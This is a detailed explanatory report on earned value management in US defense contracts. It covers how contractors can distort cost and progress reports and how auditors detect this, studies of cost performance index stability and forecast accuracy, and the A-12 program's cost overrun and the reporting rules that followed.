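The first method is a generous estimate of percent complete. It only delays the bad news, because the company can't earn more than a package's total budget. Say the company spends another $20 million on the radar and does $14 million of work, the same efficiency as before. If it stops exaggerating, its reported earned value rises from $32 million to the true figure of $42 million, so it can report only $10 million of new progress and a CPI of 0.50 for those months. Auditors may also see packages that stay at 90 percent complete for months, or new costs on packages the company has already credited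 as finished.

An honest company's reports can show the same patterns. The last tenth of a task may be the hardest, a test may reveal a defect in finished work, or a supplier may send its invoice late. You can't tell from the figures alone which explanation is right, so someone has to inspect the work.

Loading the budget onto early work is harder to catch, because the company can measure the progress of every package correctly. The early packages have more budget than the work needs, so they earn too much value. The later packages then have too little budget, and at the same true efficiency the rest of the radar would have a CPI of about 0.66. GAO warns that front-loading tends to hide problems until it is too late to correct them.

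The early sign is that the later packages have too little budget for the work they contain. This can happen honestly if the company expects its workers to get faster with practice, or if it knows too little about the later work to estimate its cost. Heavy early spending can also be legitimate, such as when a company must buy materials and tools at the start. The best time to check is soon after the contract award, when program managers review the baseline with their technical staff, as the department has asked them to do since 1994.

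Charging costs to the wrong account can hide the size of an overrun or its location. If the company moves labor costs from the antenna to the software, the radar's total cost stays the same, but the antenna's cost performance looks better than it is. If it charges the hours to another contract, the radar's reported CPI improves and another customer may pay for them.

DCMA's analysts look for three signs of this: costs on an account with no budget, costs on work finished in an earlier month, and earned value with no cost at all. Late invoices can explain costs on finished work. Earned value without cost can come from level-of-effort work, which earns its budget automatically even if a delay kept the support staff from starting. A mistyped charge number can cause any of the three. For costs with no budget, DCMA requires the contractor to correct the problem whatever the reason. These tests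 would probably miss a careful mischarge to an open package with budget to spare, which an auditor might find only by comparing timecards with what employees actually did.

Contractors can move budget from reserve to extra work, but GAO says they can't use reserve to offset an existing overrun. If a radar test fails, the company can take budget from its reserve for a second test, and it earns that budget only when it runs the test. If it instead covers an overrun by adding budget to finished packages, that budget counts as earned immediately, so earned value rises although nobody has done any more work.

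This uses up the reserve faster than the work progresses. DCMA divides the percentage of work completed by the percentage of reserve used and expects a result between 0.9 and 1.1. If the radar started with an $8 million reserve, the company has used half of it with 31 percent of the work reported complete, a ratio of about 0.6. A run of early technical failures, which is common in development, would give the same ratio. To tell the difference, an auditor would have to check whether the reserve went to new work or to old packages.

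The last method is to reset the baseline. In a single point adjustment, the company sets its variances to zero and replans the remaining work within the remaining budget. The radar's CPI jumps from 0.70 to 1.00, although the company now has only $60 million for work it originally budgeted at $72 million. If it spends another $20 million at its old efficiency, the cumulative CPI will be 0.86, but the CPI for work since the reset will be 0.58.

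The second figure is more useful, because the cumulative CPI still includes $40 million of work that the reset treated as exactly on budget. DCMA makes the same correction for contracts with an over-target baseline, which adds budget beyond what the contract provides. It counts only the work and cost since the change.

A single large reset is easy to see, but a company can get a similar result by shifting a little budget every month to match its spending, as contractors could with PERT/Cost. GAO calls this a rubber baseline. DCMA's analysts detect it by comparing the budgets for the same month in successive reports. If one report shows $4.0 million for next June and a later one shows $4.4 million, the baseline has moved by 10 percent. DCMA treats a change of more than 5 percent as a warning.

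Honest companies also have to change their baselines, for instance when the government adds work, cuts funding or changes the schedule. GAO warns that an outdated baseline makes the reports meaningless, so a company that never revised its plan would mislead its customer too. The guidelines listed by DoD (2019) therefore require contractors to control retroactive changes, prevent unauthorized ones and document the rest. An auditor can use these records to check whether each change followed a real event, such as a contract modification, but the contractor keeps them.

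## How stable the cost performance index is

Dividing a contract's budget by its cost performance index (CPI) gives a useful forecast only if the index settles while there is still time to act. Many writers on earned value say that the cumulative CPI, the figure for all work to date, hardly changes once a contract is 20 percent complete. If they are right, a contractor that has started badly can't plausibly promise to make up the loss.

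The Defense Department adopted a similar idea soon after it cancelled the A-12. According to Christensen (2004), a program manager whose best estimate of the final cost was below the CPI forecast had to justify the lower figure once the contract was 15 percent complete.

### Three tests under one name

The rule has no fixed wording. Petter, Ritschel and White (2015), in *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts*, found that its meaning had shifted as authors cited one another, and sorted the versions into three tests. The table applies each test to a contract with a budget of $100 million and a CPI of 0.80 at 20 percent complete.

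| Test | What it requires from that point on | Final CPI that passes | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The highest and lowest CPI differ by less than 0.20 | Above 0.60 and below 1.00 | $100 million to $167 million |
| Absolute interval | The final CPI is within 0.10 of the current one | 0.70 to 0.90 | $111 million to $143 million |
| Relative interval | The final CPI is within 10 percent of the current one | 0.72 to 0.88 | $114 million to $139 million |

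Even under the absolute test, an overrun of either $11 million or $43 million on this contract would confirm the rule. A program that could absorb the smaller overrun might have to cut its order to pay for the larger one.

The range test is the loosest, and it is hard to use during the work because nobody knows yet whether today's CPI will be the highest, the lowest or in between. Petter and colleagues recommend the absolute test, which a manager can apply directly to the current figure.

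### Results from defense contracts

Before 1990, the usual rule of thumb was that the CPI stabilized once a contract was 50 percent complete, but no published study supported it. Kirk Payne tested the rule in a 1990 master's thesis, and he and David Christensen published further results in 1992, using 26 cost reports from seven military aircraft programs. Under the range test, the contracts were stable from 20 percent complete. When the CPI had to stay within 10 percent of its earlier value, not all of them were stable until 50 percent complete. The 20 percent rule came from the loosest test, and later authors applied it to the stricter ones.

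In *Cost Performance Index Stability* (1993), Christensen and Heise repeated the range test on 155 contracts from 44 programs, ranging from torpedoes to satellites. From 20 percent complete onward, the CPI varied by less than 0.20 on 134 of the contracts (86 percent). From 50 percent complete onward, it varied that little on all but two.

The study reported that the index was stable from 20 percent complete "with a 95 percent confidence interval". That interval is for the average range, which was 0.115, give or take 0.012. About one in seven contracts was not stable, so the phrase doesn't mean that 95 percent of contracts were. The study used contracts chosen by judgement instead of at random.

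Their clearest result was that the CPI tended to fall over the life of a contract. The trend line they fitted to each contract's CPI sloped down for 126 contracts and up for 29. Heise (1991) warned in *A Review of Cost Performance Index Stability*, the thesis behind the article, that the final CPI would probably be lower than the one at 20 percent complete. A cost forecast based on the early CPI is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

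Petter and colleagues applied all three tests to 209 contracts from the department's largest programs between 1987 and 2012. At 20 percent complete, 83 percent of the contracts passed the range test, close to the result from 1993. Only 56 percent passed the absolute test and 55 percent the relative test, so the 20 percent rule in its best-known wording held for little more than half of the contracts. The share passing the absolute test didn't reach 80 percent until the contracts were 55 percent complete.

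Long development contracts may take even longer. Vuu, Ritschel and colleagues (2025) examined 27 of them in *Analyzing stability of estimates at completion for long duration development efforts* and found that the average forecast based on the CPI came within 10 percent of the final cost only at about 70 percent complete. Earlier studies that didn't single out long contracts put that point at 50 and 55 percent. The exact figure is uncertain with 27 contracts, but buyers most need an early warning on contracts like these.

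### Why smaller projects settle later

Kym Henderson and Ofer Zwikael challenged the rule in 2008 with data on construction and technology projects in Britain, Israel and Australia. They found that the index often settled only after 80 percent of the work was done. They also judged from charts in an unpublished 1996 study of defense contracts that the index often settled as late as 70 or 80 percent complete. Reading charts by eye is weak evidence, but Petter and colleagues' figures partly support this reading, since the share of contracts passing the absolute test did not exceed 90 percent until contracts were 75 percent complete.

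Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Clayson, Thal and White (2018), in *Cost performance index stability*, calculated when the CPI became stable for each of 136 environmental cleanup projects run by a US federal agency. The median was 24 percent complete under the range test, 41 percent when they required every later CPI to stay within 0.10 of the current one, and 12 percent when they compared the current CPI only with the final one.

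The lowest of these figures is misleading because an index can come close to its final value early and then move away. In Clayson and colleagues' made-up example, the CPI is 1.15 at 20 percent complete and 1.10 at the end, but it varies so much in between that it doesn't settle for good until 60 percent. On the real projects, they tested whether the CPI at 20 percent complete was within 0.10 of its final value, and rejected the rule.

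The studies also measure completion differently. Christensen and Heise divided earned value by the total budget, while Clayson and colleagues reported completion as a share of the project's duration. Projects often start slowly, so one that has used 20 percent of its time may have done much less than 20 percent of its work. Cleanup projects that started slowly would therefore look less stable at a given percentage than they would on the defense studies' measure, and only those that started unusually fast would look more stable.

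Short projects also produce few reports. *Empirical Study of Relationship Between Cost Performance Index Stability and Project Cost* (Amini Khafri, Dawson-Edwards and colleagues, 2018) examined 35 industrial construction projects by one contractor in northern Alberta. None had a stable CPI at 20 percent complete, and 43 percent never reached stability. The projects lasted seven months on average, so 20 percent of that time was about six weeks, enough for perhaps one monthly report. A large defense contract at the same stage may have a year of reports.

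Size may matter for a similar reason, because one bad work package has little effect on the average of thousands. Among the cleanup projects, those with budgets of at least $100 million settled at a median of 19 percent complete, compared with 60 percent for smaller ones. But Clayson and colleagues tested more than 40 characteristics and regrouped some of the data until they found a significant difference or gave up, so some of the reported differences are probably due to chance, though the one for size is among the strongest.

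The defense studies probably make the index look steadier than it is because they leave out some contracts. Petter and colleagues started with 822 contracts and removed 165 that had an over-target baseline. Such a baseline adds budget and restarts the cumulative figures, which is a good technical reason to drop these contracts. But contractors usually ask for one because they can no longer meet the old plan. If a fifth of all contracts had an over-target baseline and every one counted as unstable, the share passing the absolute test at 20 percent complete would fall from 56 percent to about 45 percent. Petter and colleagues point out that nobody can predict which contracts will need one, so a manager at 20 percent complete doesn't know whether the published results apply.

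### How much of the stability is arithmetic

A cumulative index becomes steadier as a project goes on, even if the work itself does not. Mosaic Projects' *The CPI Stability Myth* gives two reasons. The index covers more and more work packages, so a mistake in any one of them matters less, and closed packages can't change. The author guesses that perhaps 1 percent of packages are closed when a project is 5 percent complete, and as many as 40 percent when it is half complete.

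Suppose a contractor with a $100 million budget has completed $20 million of work at a CPI of 0.80, so it has spent $25 million. It then solves its problems and does the remaining $80 million of work at a CPI of 0.90, which costs $88.9 million. The final CPI is:

100 ÷ (25 + 88.9) ≈ 0.88

The contractor has cut its overrun from 25 cents to 11 cents for each dollar of budgeted work, but its cumulative CPI has risen by only 0.08. The contract therefore passes all three tests and counts in the statistics as evidence that contractors' performance doesn't change after 20 percent.

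More generally, if a contractor has done a share *w* of the work at a CPI of *a* and does the rest at a CPI of *b*, then:

final CPI = 1 ÷ (*w* ÷ *a* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *b*)

The table uses this formula to show how much performance could change on a contract with a current CPI of 0.80 and still leave the final CPI between 0.70 and 0.90.

| Work complete | Spent so far | What the remaining work could cost | CPI on the remaining work |
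|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $25.0 million | $86 million to $118 million | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| 50% | $62.5 million | $49 million to $80 million | 0.62 to 1.03 |
| 80% | $100.0 million | $11 million to $43 million | 0.47 to 1.80 |

At 80 percent complete, the contractor could do the remaining work at less than half the planned efficiency, or at nearly twice it, and the index would still count as stable. This is much of the reason nearly every contract in the studies passes the stability test by then, and a late pass is almost no evidence of how the contractor is performing.

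At 20 percent complete, most of the work is still to come, so averaging does much less to keep the index stable. For the index to stay stable from that point, the remaining work has to go roughly as well as the early work did. Because 56 percent of defense contracts pass the absolute test at that stage, some of the stability is real, and a contractor's early efficiency is a fair guide to its later efficiency. Averaging also can't explain why the index fell on four contracts out of five, because it makes later changes smaller without favoring either direction.

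Christensen and Heise removed the accumulated history by calculating the CPI for separate three-month periods after the halfway point. Its range stayed under 0.20 on only 6 percent of contracts, compared with 32 percent for six-month periods. The average range of the three-month CPI was above 1, so a typical contractor's efficiency seemed to swing from one quarter to another by more than the whole planned rate. Some of that swing must come from bookkeeping, because the range on one contract was 17.7, and no workforce becomes that much more productive between quarters. A late invoice, or credit for several months' work booked at once, could produce such a figure.

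### What a steady index says about honesty

Christensen and Heise thought a stable CPI might be evidence that a contractor's management system met the government's criteria, because it would suggest that managers were finding problems and correcting them promptly. But if managers were correcting the problems behind an overrun, the CPI should often recover, and it seldom did, so a steady CPI of 0.80 may mean that managers are not fixing the problems.

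A larger problem with using stability to judge the reports themselves is that the studies compare a contractor's early reports with its later ones. They therefore measure whether the reports are consistent, and reports can be consistent without being accurate.

Suppose three companies each have a $100 million budget and report a CPI of 0.80. Company A measures its progress carefully, and 0.80 is its true efficiency. It finishes at a cost of $125 million.

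Company B's true CPI is 0.70, but it overstates its progress by a seventh, so it also reports 0.80. It can do this until it has claimed credit for the entire $100 million, when it has spent $125 million and finished only $87.5 million of the work. The rest costs another $17.9 million, with no budget left to earn, so its reported CPI falls to 0.70 by the end. The contract still passes the absolute test because the change is exactly 0.10, even though the company hid an $18 million cost for nearly the whole contract. It fails the relative test, which is slightly stricter here.

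Company C also works at 0.70 but charges an eighth of its costs to another customer's contract, so it reports 0.80 from the first month to the last. Its reported index is perfectly stable by every test, and its reported final cost equals Company A's.

Contractors could also adjust the timing of credit to make the index look smooth. For example, a company might spend $5 million a month and complete $3 million of work in March and $5 million in April, but claim $4 million each month. Both months would show a CPI of 0.80, when the true figures were 0.60 and 1.00. The cumulative figure would be correct by the end of April, but the buyer would have missed a warning in March that might have justified contacting the contractor.

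The studies provide some evidence against widespread smoothing of this kind. If most contractors had been doing it, their three-month figures should have been steady, but those figures varied wildly. The studies provide less evidence against a constant bias. The CPI usually declines, as it would if contractors exaggerated their early progress or gave early work too much budget, because the shortfall has to appear later. But the CPI would also decline if contractors did the easy work first, or if testing at the end of development revealed faults nobody knew about. The index alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

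Comparing contract types is a rough test of whether incentives affect the reports, because contract type changes what a company gains by hiding an overrun. Petter and colleagues found no difference in CPI stability between fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts. This could mean that incentives had little effect on the reports, or that companies had reasons to distort them to a similar degree under both types.

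Honest corrections can make an index look worse. If a company discovers that it has credited work that isn't finished, it should take the credit back, which can make that month's earned value negative. Clayson and colleagues found that the index settled at a median of 64 percent complete in cleanup projects with such negative entries, compared with 34 percent in the others. They suggest that managers treat negative entries as a possible sign of trouble and investigate them. That is sensible, but if the investigation feels like a punishment, staff will learn to leave the mistake in place and absorb it slowly. Amini Khafri and colleagues name poor reporting of costs or progress as a possible reason the index settled late in their construction projects, so instability may come from bad data as well as from corrected data.

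A contractor's staff usually know things that the index leaves out. On the Alberta projects where the CPI never settled, the company's own forecasts had less than half the average error of forecasts based on the CPI alone. The company's forecasts also took account of factors such as unapproved changes and materials on order. They were for its own use, so it had little reason to make the expected results look better than they were.

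The A-12 program shows that a company can report a bad index candidly and still be unrealistic about what it means. According to Christensen and Heise, the program's cumulative CPI was 0.76, and the contractors would have needed 1.22 on the remaining work to finish within the budget. That would have been an improvement of about 60 percent in an index that seldom improves. Both figures came from the contractors' own data. The government's independent forecasts were as much as $1 billion above the contractors' forecast. Chester Paul Beach, who led the Navy's inquiry, concluded that the facts did not support the lower estimates that the contractors and the government's program manager had endorsed.

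## Contractors' forecasts of final cost against what contracts cost

The A-12's contractors could forecast a lower cost than the index formulas gave because the Defense Department doesn't prescribe a formula. According to Christensen's *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts*, the department requires only that a contractor's estimate at completion (EAC) be rational. Companies often build the estimate from the bottom up. Control account managers estimate the cost of their unfinished work, and the company adds these figures to what it has already spent. The company must do this for the whole contract at least once a year, and it updates the total in its monthly reports as needed.

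The managers' forecast can be better than one computed from the CPI, because they know things that an average of past work leaves out. Suppose the radar company's $8 million overrun came from redesigning an antenna that failed its first test. If the new antenna works and everything else is going to plan, the rest of the radar may well cost what the budget allows, in which case the formula's $125 million is too high. But the formula gives the same result whoever uses it, while managers who want the program to continue may forecast too low. Nobody can check their forecast by inspecting work that hasn't started.

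### The efficiency a forecast requires

An analyst can test a contractor's forecast by working out how efficient the contractor would have to be from now on. The to-complete performance index (TCPI) is the budget for the remaining work divided by the money that the forecast leaves for it:

TCPI = (budget at completion − earned value) ÷ (estimate at completion − actual cost)

The radar has a budget of $100 million, and the company has completed $32 million of work for $40 million. If it forecasts a final cost of $108 million, then:

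TCPI = (100 − 32) ÷ (108 − 40) = 68 ÷ 68 = 1.00

The company's CPI so far is 0.80, so its forecast assumes that it will be 25 percent more efficient for the rest of the contract. The table shows what other forecasts would require.

| Forecast of final cost | Money left for the remaining work | TCPI | Change from 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $60 million | 1.13 | 42% better |
| $108 million | $68 million | 1.00 | 25% better |
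| $115 million | $75 million | 0.91 | 13% better |
| $125 million | $85 million | 0.80 | None |
| $146 million | $106 million | 0.64 | 20% worse |

A final cost of $108 million would also mean a final CPI of 0.93, which is further from 0.80 than the stability rule allows. The forecast could still be right, but the company should be able to say what will change. The finished antenna redesign would be a good explanation, and an analyst could check it by looking at the CPI of the other accounts.

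Christensen suggests a quicker test, comparing a contractor's forecast overrun with its current overrun. The radar company is $8 million over budget and expects to finish $8 million over. A lower forecast would mean it expected to recover some of the overrun.

Both tests work only if the company reports earned value honestly. If the completed radar work is really worth $28 million, the company's true CPI is 0.70, and it must raise that by about half, to 72 ÷ 68 = 1.06, on the remaining work to meet its forecast. A company that exaggerates its progress also makes its forecast look more plausible.

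### Forecasts before the A-12's cancellation

Wayne Abba and Gary Christle, two senior Pentagon analysts, had noticed from more than 500 contracts that once a contract was 15 percent complete, it was very unlikely to finish with a smaller overrun than it already had. Christensen tested this on 64 completed contracts, which finished 18 percent over budget on average, with results ranging from 3 percent under to 109 percent over. When the contracts were between 10 and 70 percent complete, their average overrun to date was significantly smaller than their average final overrun.

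This result is about averages, so a particular contract could still recover. He also reported that overruns tend to grow, but he tested this with a trend line forced through zero. Such a line would slope upward even if the average overrun had stayed the same.

In *Cost overrun optimism* (1994), Christensen compared the final overruns on 64 contracts with those that contractors and government program offices had forecast. Both had been too optimistic throughout the contracts' lives, whatever the contract type, weapon type or military service. He had noted in an earlier article that a program office's forecast is usually higher than the contractor's, but may also be unrealistic because the office has to argue for its own program. His 1996 study of project advocacy attributed some of the optimism to pressure to save programs from cancellation.

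### The A-12's two sets of forecasts

In January 1988 the Navy gave a team of McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics the contract to develop the A-12, a stealth bomber for aircraft carriers that was meant to replace the A-6. The target cost was $3.981 billion and the ceiling price was $4.777 billion, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). The contractors had to pay any cost above the ceiling, so forecasting a higher cost meant admitting that they would lose money.

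Debbie D'Angelo, the program's lead cost analyst, read the contractors' monthly reports and advised the program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, who reported to senior defense officials every quarter. David Christensen and Robin Boneck compared the two sets of figures in a 2013 teaching case for IMA, an association of management accountants.

| Date | Elberfeld's official forecast | D'Angelo's advice to Elberfeld |
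|---|---|---|
| Early 1989 | $4.12 billion | $4.575 billion, or about $5 billion at worst |
| May 1989 | $4.415 billion | $200 million above the ceiling |
| Summer 1989 | Same as in May | Over $200 million above the ceiling |

D'Angelo's office expected her written estimate to be the lowest available, the forecast from the cumulative CPI. Her supervisor later said this gave the program manager "maximum flexibility in representing his program". She also gave Elberfeld higher figures, and complained to her supervisor that Elberfeld was ignoring them. Elberfeld said he had other information suggesting the contractors' performance would improve. According to Christensen and Heise, the Navy's inquiry criticized him for treating the CPI forecast as a ceiling on the final cost when experience showed it was a floor.

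Other officials came close to the higher figures. In August 1989 Tom Hafer, a budget analyst in the Defense Department Comptroller's office, visited McDonnell Douglas and found that the company had completed less than half of the tooling it needed to start production. He estimated that the program was two years late and at least $500 million over the ceiling. The A-12 was so secret that he had to read the program office's written answers at that office and could not take notes. D'Angelo was under orders not to discuss her data with him, but she nodded slightly when he told her his conclusion. The Comptroller withdrew Hafer's draft after Elberfeld and more senior officials objected.

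In December 1989 Secretary of Defense Richard Cheney ordered a review of four major aircraft programs. When a cost analyst on the review asked D'Angelo whether there were estimates besides the official one, she said yes but didn't offer them, and the analyst didn't ask to see them.

Secrecy had also kept out the Pentagon office that routinely checked such forecasts, where Christle and Abba worked. The office gained access on March 26, 1990, and Abba (2026) recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that Christle almost immediately reported that the contract would cost at least $1 billion more than the ceiling. Christle based this figure only on the contractors' own reports.

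### What the contractors knew

The contractors' forecast also affected the Navy's monthly payments to them. The Navy reimbursed 80 percent of their allowable costs as the work went on, but if the forecast rose above the ceiling, officials had to reduce the payments so that the government wouldn't finance the expected loss.

McDonnell Douglas prepared higher estimates on April 5 and May 29, 1990. Either would have shown a loss, but the team didn't use them in its payment requests. DCAA later calculated that the Navy had overpaid the two companies by more than $227 million and referred the matter to criminal investigators. The Inspector General therefore left open the question of when the contractors first knew about the overrun.

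John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, telephoned the two chief executives on April 13, eight days after the first of those estimates. McDonnell Douglas told him the cost would stay within the ceiling, although its chief executive may not have seen the estimate. The Navy's inquiry found that General Dynamics' chief executive told Betti the same, but later said he had thought the cost might exceed the ceiling by $100 million to $300 million. Abba recalls that General Dynamics disclosed this risk during the call.

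Betti had already heard Christle's figure but trusted the Navy and the contractors more, because he saw Christle as "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. On April 26 Cheney told Congress that the program seemed reasonably well handled. On May 31 the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would be late, that the plane wouldn't meet some specifications, and that they couldn't absorb the overrun.

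The two companies had agreed to split profits and losses equally, but General Dynamics then reported a $450 million loss to its shareholders, and McDonnell Douglas reported none. McDonnell Douglas had cut its earlier cost estimate by about $390 million because it expected savings from layoffs, cost-cutting and lower procurement costs. It offset its remaining loss by counting on claims against the government that it hadn't yet submitted. The Inspector General called the cost-cutting plans vague and unsupported.

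### The Navy's inquiry and the rule that followed

Chester Paul Beach's inquiry interviewed 60 people and collected about 9,000 documents. It rejected Elberfeld's projections and concluded that the contractors should have reported costs above the ceiling during the 1990 review. The inquiry did not blame the earned value systems. Navy reviewers had found that both companies used theirs properly, and analysts had read the trends correctly. According to Abba, an admiral had suppressed the bad cost figures so they would not distract a senior Navy official from approving the program's next step. Government staff at both plants had also approved payments without comparing the companies' costs with the physical work.

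The Navy forced Vice Admiral Richard Gentz to retire and censured Elberfeld and another admiral. Betti resigned after the Inspector General criticized him for accepting general assurances without making anyone show what was wrong with Christle's figures. Abba, who worked for Christle, thought this was unfair to Betti, who had done more than any predecessor to make costs matter.

Nobody knows what the A-12 would have cost, because the Navy terminated the contract in January 1991. In December 1990 the program office estimated $7.5 billion, excluding the government's own costs, and a Pentagon cost group estimated $10.6 billion, including them. Both estimates were far above the $5.3 billion to $6.6 billion that the index formulas had given for April. The contractors contested the termination in court, in a dispute that lasted until 2014.

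After the cancellation, the Defense Department required program managers to justify any best estimate below the CPI forecast once work was 15 percent complete, and to report best-case and worst-case estimates. The program's cost analysts must also explain why if their own best judgement is below the CPI forecast. Contractors must report a range too.

In April 1990 the A-12 was 37 percent complete and $459 million over budget, and its contractors were forecasting a final overrun of $354 million. Under the new rule, a program manager who accepted that forecast would have had to explain how the contractors would recover $105 million. Christensen and Rees, in *Is the CPI-Based EAC a Lower Bound to the Final Cost*, also argue that the rule protects analysts from pressure to agree to a low forecast.

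The rule's weakness is that it treats the CPI forecast as good enough. GAO's *Project Future Performance* notes that this formula, which D'Angelo's office chose to put in writing, typically gives the lowest possible estimate. A manager can report that number without giving a reason, even if every analyst in the office expects the contract to cost more.

### Forecasts after the A-12

The best comparison of the different forecasts is in Christensen's *Is the Cumulative SCI-Based EAC an Upper Bound to the Final Cost* (2004), which examined 120 defense contracts from 1992 to 2003. The table shows how far the average forecast was below or above the final cost.

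| Work complete | CPI formula | Formula using both indices | Contractor | Program office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.1% below | 18.1% below | 16.4% below | 16.3% below |
| 50% | 10.5% below | 8.2% below | 5.8% below | 2.8% below |
| 70% | 3.2% below | 2.1% below | 0.8% above | 2.6% above |

Before the cancellation, forecasts by contractors and program offices had often averaged less than those from the CPI formula. Afterward, they were higher than the forecasts from both formulas at every stage. Christensen took this as a sign that officials and contractors were suppressing bad news less. The timing fits the new rule, but other reforms of the 1990s could also have contributed.

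The contractors' forecasts were less biased than the formula's but no more accurate for a single contract. Halfway through the work, the contractors' errors were more scattered, and the typical (root-mean-square) error was slightly over 20 percent for both. At least one contractor forecast at 20 percent complete was 100 percent below the final cost, which means it was recorded as zero. The figure was presumably missing, and the zero makes contractors look slightly more optimistic than they were.

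Some of the shortfall probably has nothing to do with optimism. Christensen and Rees studied 52 contracts that began after 1991 and found that the CPI forecast at 20 percent complete was on average 10.7 percent below the final cost. In *EAC Evaluation Methods*, Christensen and Templin (2002) report that the average CPI for what appear to be the same 52 contracts fell only from 0.977 to 0.964, which adds about 1.4 percent to the cost.

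Most of the gap must therefore have come from budget growth of roughly 10 percent. The government may have ordered more work, or the contractors may have released management reserve into the baseline. Contractors can't be blamed for failing to forecast the cost of work that hadn't been ordered, although some of it may have been foreseeable.

These studies use "lower bound" loosely. The 52 contracts cost more than the CPI forecast on average, but the forecast errors varied so much that, if they were normally distributed, about three in ten contracts would have cost less than forecast.

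Christensen and Templin tested whether cost performance still got worse after contracts were 20 percent complete, using 240 contracts from before, during and after the A-12's cancellation. They did not test the lower bound. The 147 contracts that ended before 1992 overran by an average of 6.5 percent and the 52 that began afterward by 4.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In the later group, cost performance no longer got significantly worse after 20 percent complete, except on development and Army contracts.

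The 41 contracts under way at the end of 1991 finished 13.9 percent over budget. Long contracts are more likely than short ones to be under way on any given date. Contracts that began after 1991 may look better partly because only fairly short ones could end in time for the study. The 2004 results support this explanation, because with 120 contracts instead of 52 the average shortfall of the CPI forecast at 20 percent complete roughly doubled.

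### When forecasts become accurate

Kim, White and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting reliability of estimates at completion for department of defense contracts*, repeated Christensen's 1996 work on newer data, starting from 451 contracts with 863 separately priced items. The table shows how much of the work was complete when the average forecast came within 10 percent of the final cost, both in their study and for Vuu and colleagues' development contracts, which each lasted at least five years.

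| Study | CPI formula | Formula using both indices |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen, 1996, all contracts | 50% | From the start |
| Christensen, 1996, development only | 60% | 20% |
| Kim and colleagues | 55% | 50% |
| Vuu and colleagues | 70% | 70% |

In the 1996 results, the pessimistic formula gave managers a usable forecast from the first reports. That advantage had nearly disappeared in Kim and colleagues' data. They suggest that newer contracts have a schedule index close to 1, so multiplying by it changes the forecast little. Contractors may be finishing work on time more often or revising their schedules more often, either of which would keep the index high.

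Forecasts were less accurate on cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts and when the contractor had not broken the work down in much detail. NASA found something similar on a small set of its own projects, where the earned value forecast at the halfway point was within 13 percent of the final cost. Budgets changed a lot before then, and NASA had replanned some of the projects.

These are averages, in which forecasts that are too high cancel out those that are too low, so the cost of a single contract can take longer to become predictable. Kim and colleagues and Vuu and colleagues tested only formulas, so their results don't show whether contractors' own forecasts have improved since 2003.

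### Optimism or manipulation

A forecast can be too low because the contractor sincerely believed it, because the government later added work, or because someone hid a higher number. The averages can't separate these causes because all three leave the forecast below the final cost. Program offices also forecast too low, even though their staff earn no fee from the contract. Christensen and Rees point to managers who are reluctant to admit that a project is failing because they want to protect it or their own reputations. The Navy Secretary told Congress that the A-12's managers were "can do" people who did not admit failure lightly.

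This also makes it harder to say that the contractor was deceiving the buyer, because Elberfeld, who represented the buyer, had higher estimates from his own analyst. Christensen and Templin write that program managers don't always tolerate an accurate forecast, especially if it could threaten the program's funding. A contractor has little reason to forecast a high cost when its customer wants a low one. Cheney and Congress, who decided whether the program would continue, were the ones without the real figures.

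The strongest evidence of manipulation is a second, higher estimate that somebody kept back. A wrong forecast proves little by itself, but when there is an estimate dated April 5, investigators can ask who saw it and why the company used a different figure to bill the Navy. Even then, McDonnell Douglas could have argued that the April estimate was a draft that left out planned savings. Elberfeld's case is less clear because he had a reason for preferring the lower figure, though the inquiry found that reason inadequate.

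The inquiry recommended rewarding program managers who reported the full range of risks. The analysts who had done so were not all rewarded. Christle, whose superiors had backed him, later received a medal, partly for his work on the A-12. According to congressional investigators, Hafer and D'Angelo got lower performance ratings. Hafer's superiors moved him to missile programs, and D'Angelo left the Defense Department.

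## Compliance reviews of the reporting system rather than the reported numbers

Navy reviewers found that both A-12 contractors used their earned value systems properly, yet the forecasts that reached Congress were badly wrong. DCMA makes the same kind of judgement about contractors' systems for the whole Defense Department. When it approves a system, it accepts that the contractor has sound procedures for planning work, recording progress and updating forecasts, and that its staff follow them, but it doesn't certify that any particular month's figures are accurate.

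### What the standard requires

The procedures have to satisfy EIA-748, an industry standard that until February 2026 had 32 guidelines in five groups. Five guidelines dealt with organizing the work, ten with planning and budgeting, six with accounting, six with analyzing results and five with revising the plan. They covered how the radar company in the earlier examples built its baseline and credited progress, and required it to explain large variances. Guideline 30 dealt with retroactive changes to amounts the company had already reported.

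The guidelines leave the methods to the company. None of them sets an acceptable CPI, so a contractor can spend twice its budget and still comply if it reports the overrun properly. The company must also decide what counts as progress on an antenna, but its engineer still has to judge whether the antenna is 45 or 60 percent finished.

The new edition, EIA-748-E, has 27 guidelines. *Revitalizing Earned Value Management Systems (EVMS)*, published by Humphreys & Associates, a consulting firm that sells earned value services, reports that the revision deleted four guidelines, added two, and reworded or merged the others. Deleting four of the previous 32 and adding two would leave 30, so the mergers must have removed three more.

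The Defense Department's rules still use the old numbering. Its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 34*, signed in December 2025 and effective February 1, 2026, lists 16 "high-risk" guidelines by number, including 28, 30 and 32, but the new edition of the standard ends at 27. The department is updating its guide to the standard, and DCMA plans to revise its tests after that.

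### From review to withheld payments

A company that bids for a cost-reimbursement or incentive contract of $100 million or more must show that the government has found its system compliant, or submit a plan to make it compliant. The radar contract, with a budget of $100 million plus a fee, would just meet this threshold. A company without approval can still win the contract and report from its existing system while it carries out the plan, so the buyer may have to rely on an unapproved system in the early months.

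DCMA's reviewers first check the company's written description of its system against each guideline, then test the company's data to see whether its staff follow the description. DCMA (2022) listed 142 tests, of which 59 were automated, 75 were manual and 8 combined the two. Reviewers also interview control account managers, who might have to explain why they chose a certain measure of progress or why their forecast stayed the same after an overrun. These interviews can reveal that a manager signs the reports but has never used them.

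The reviewers send their findings to the contracting officer, who decides whether the system has a material weakness. Under the current rules, it has one if there is a "reasonable possibility" that the company's controls will fail to prevent a material misstatement or to catch it in time. A chance that is "more than remote but less than likely" is enough, so the officer doesn't have to show that any reported figure was wrong.

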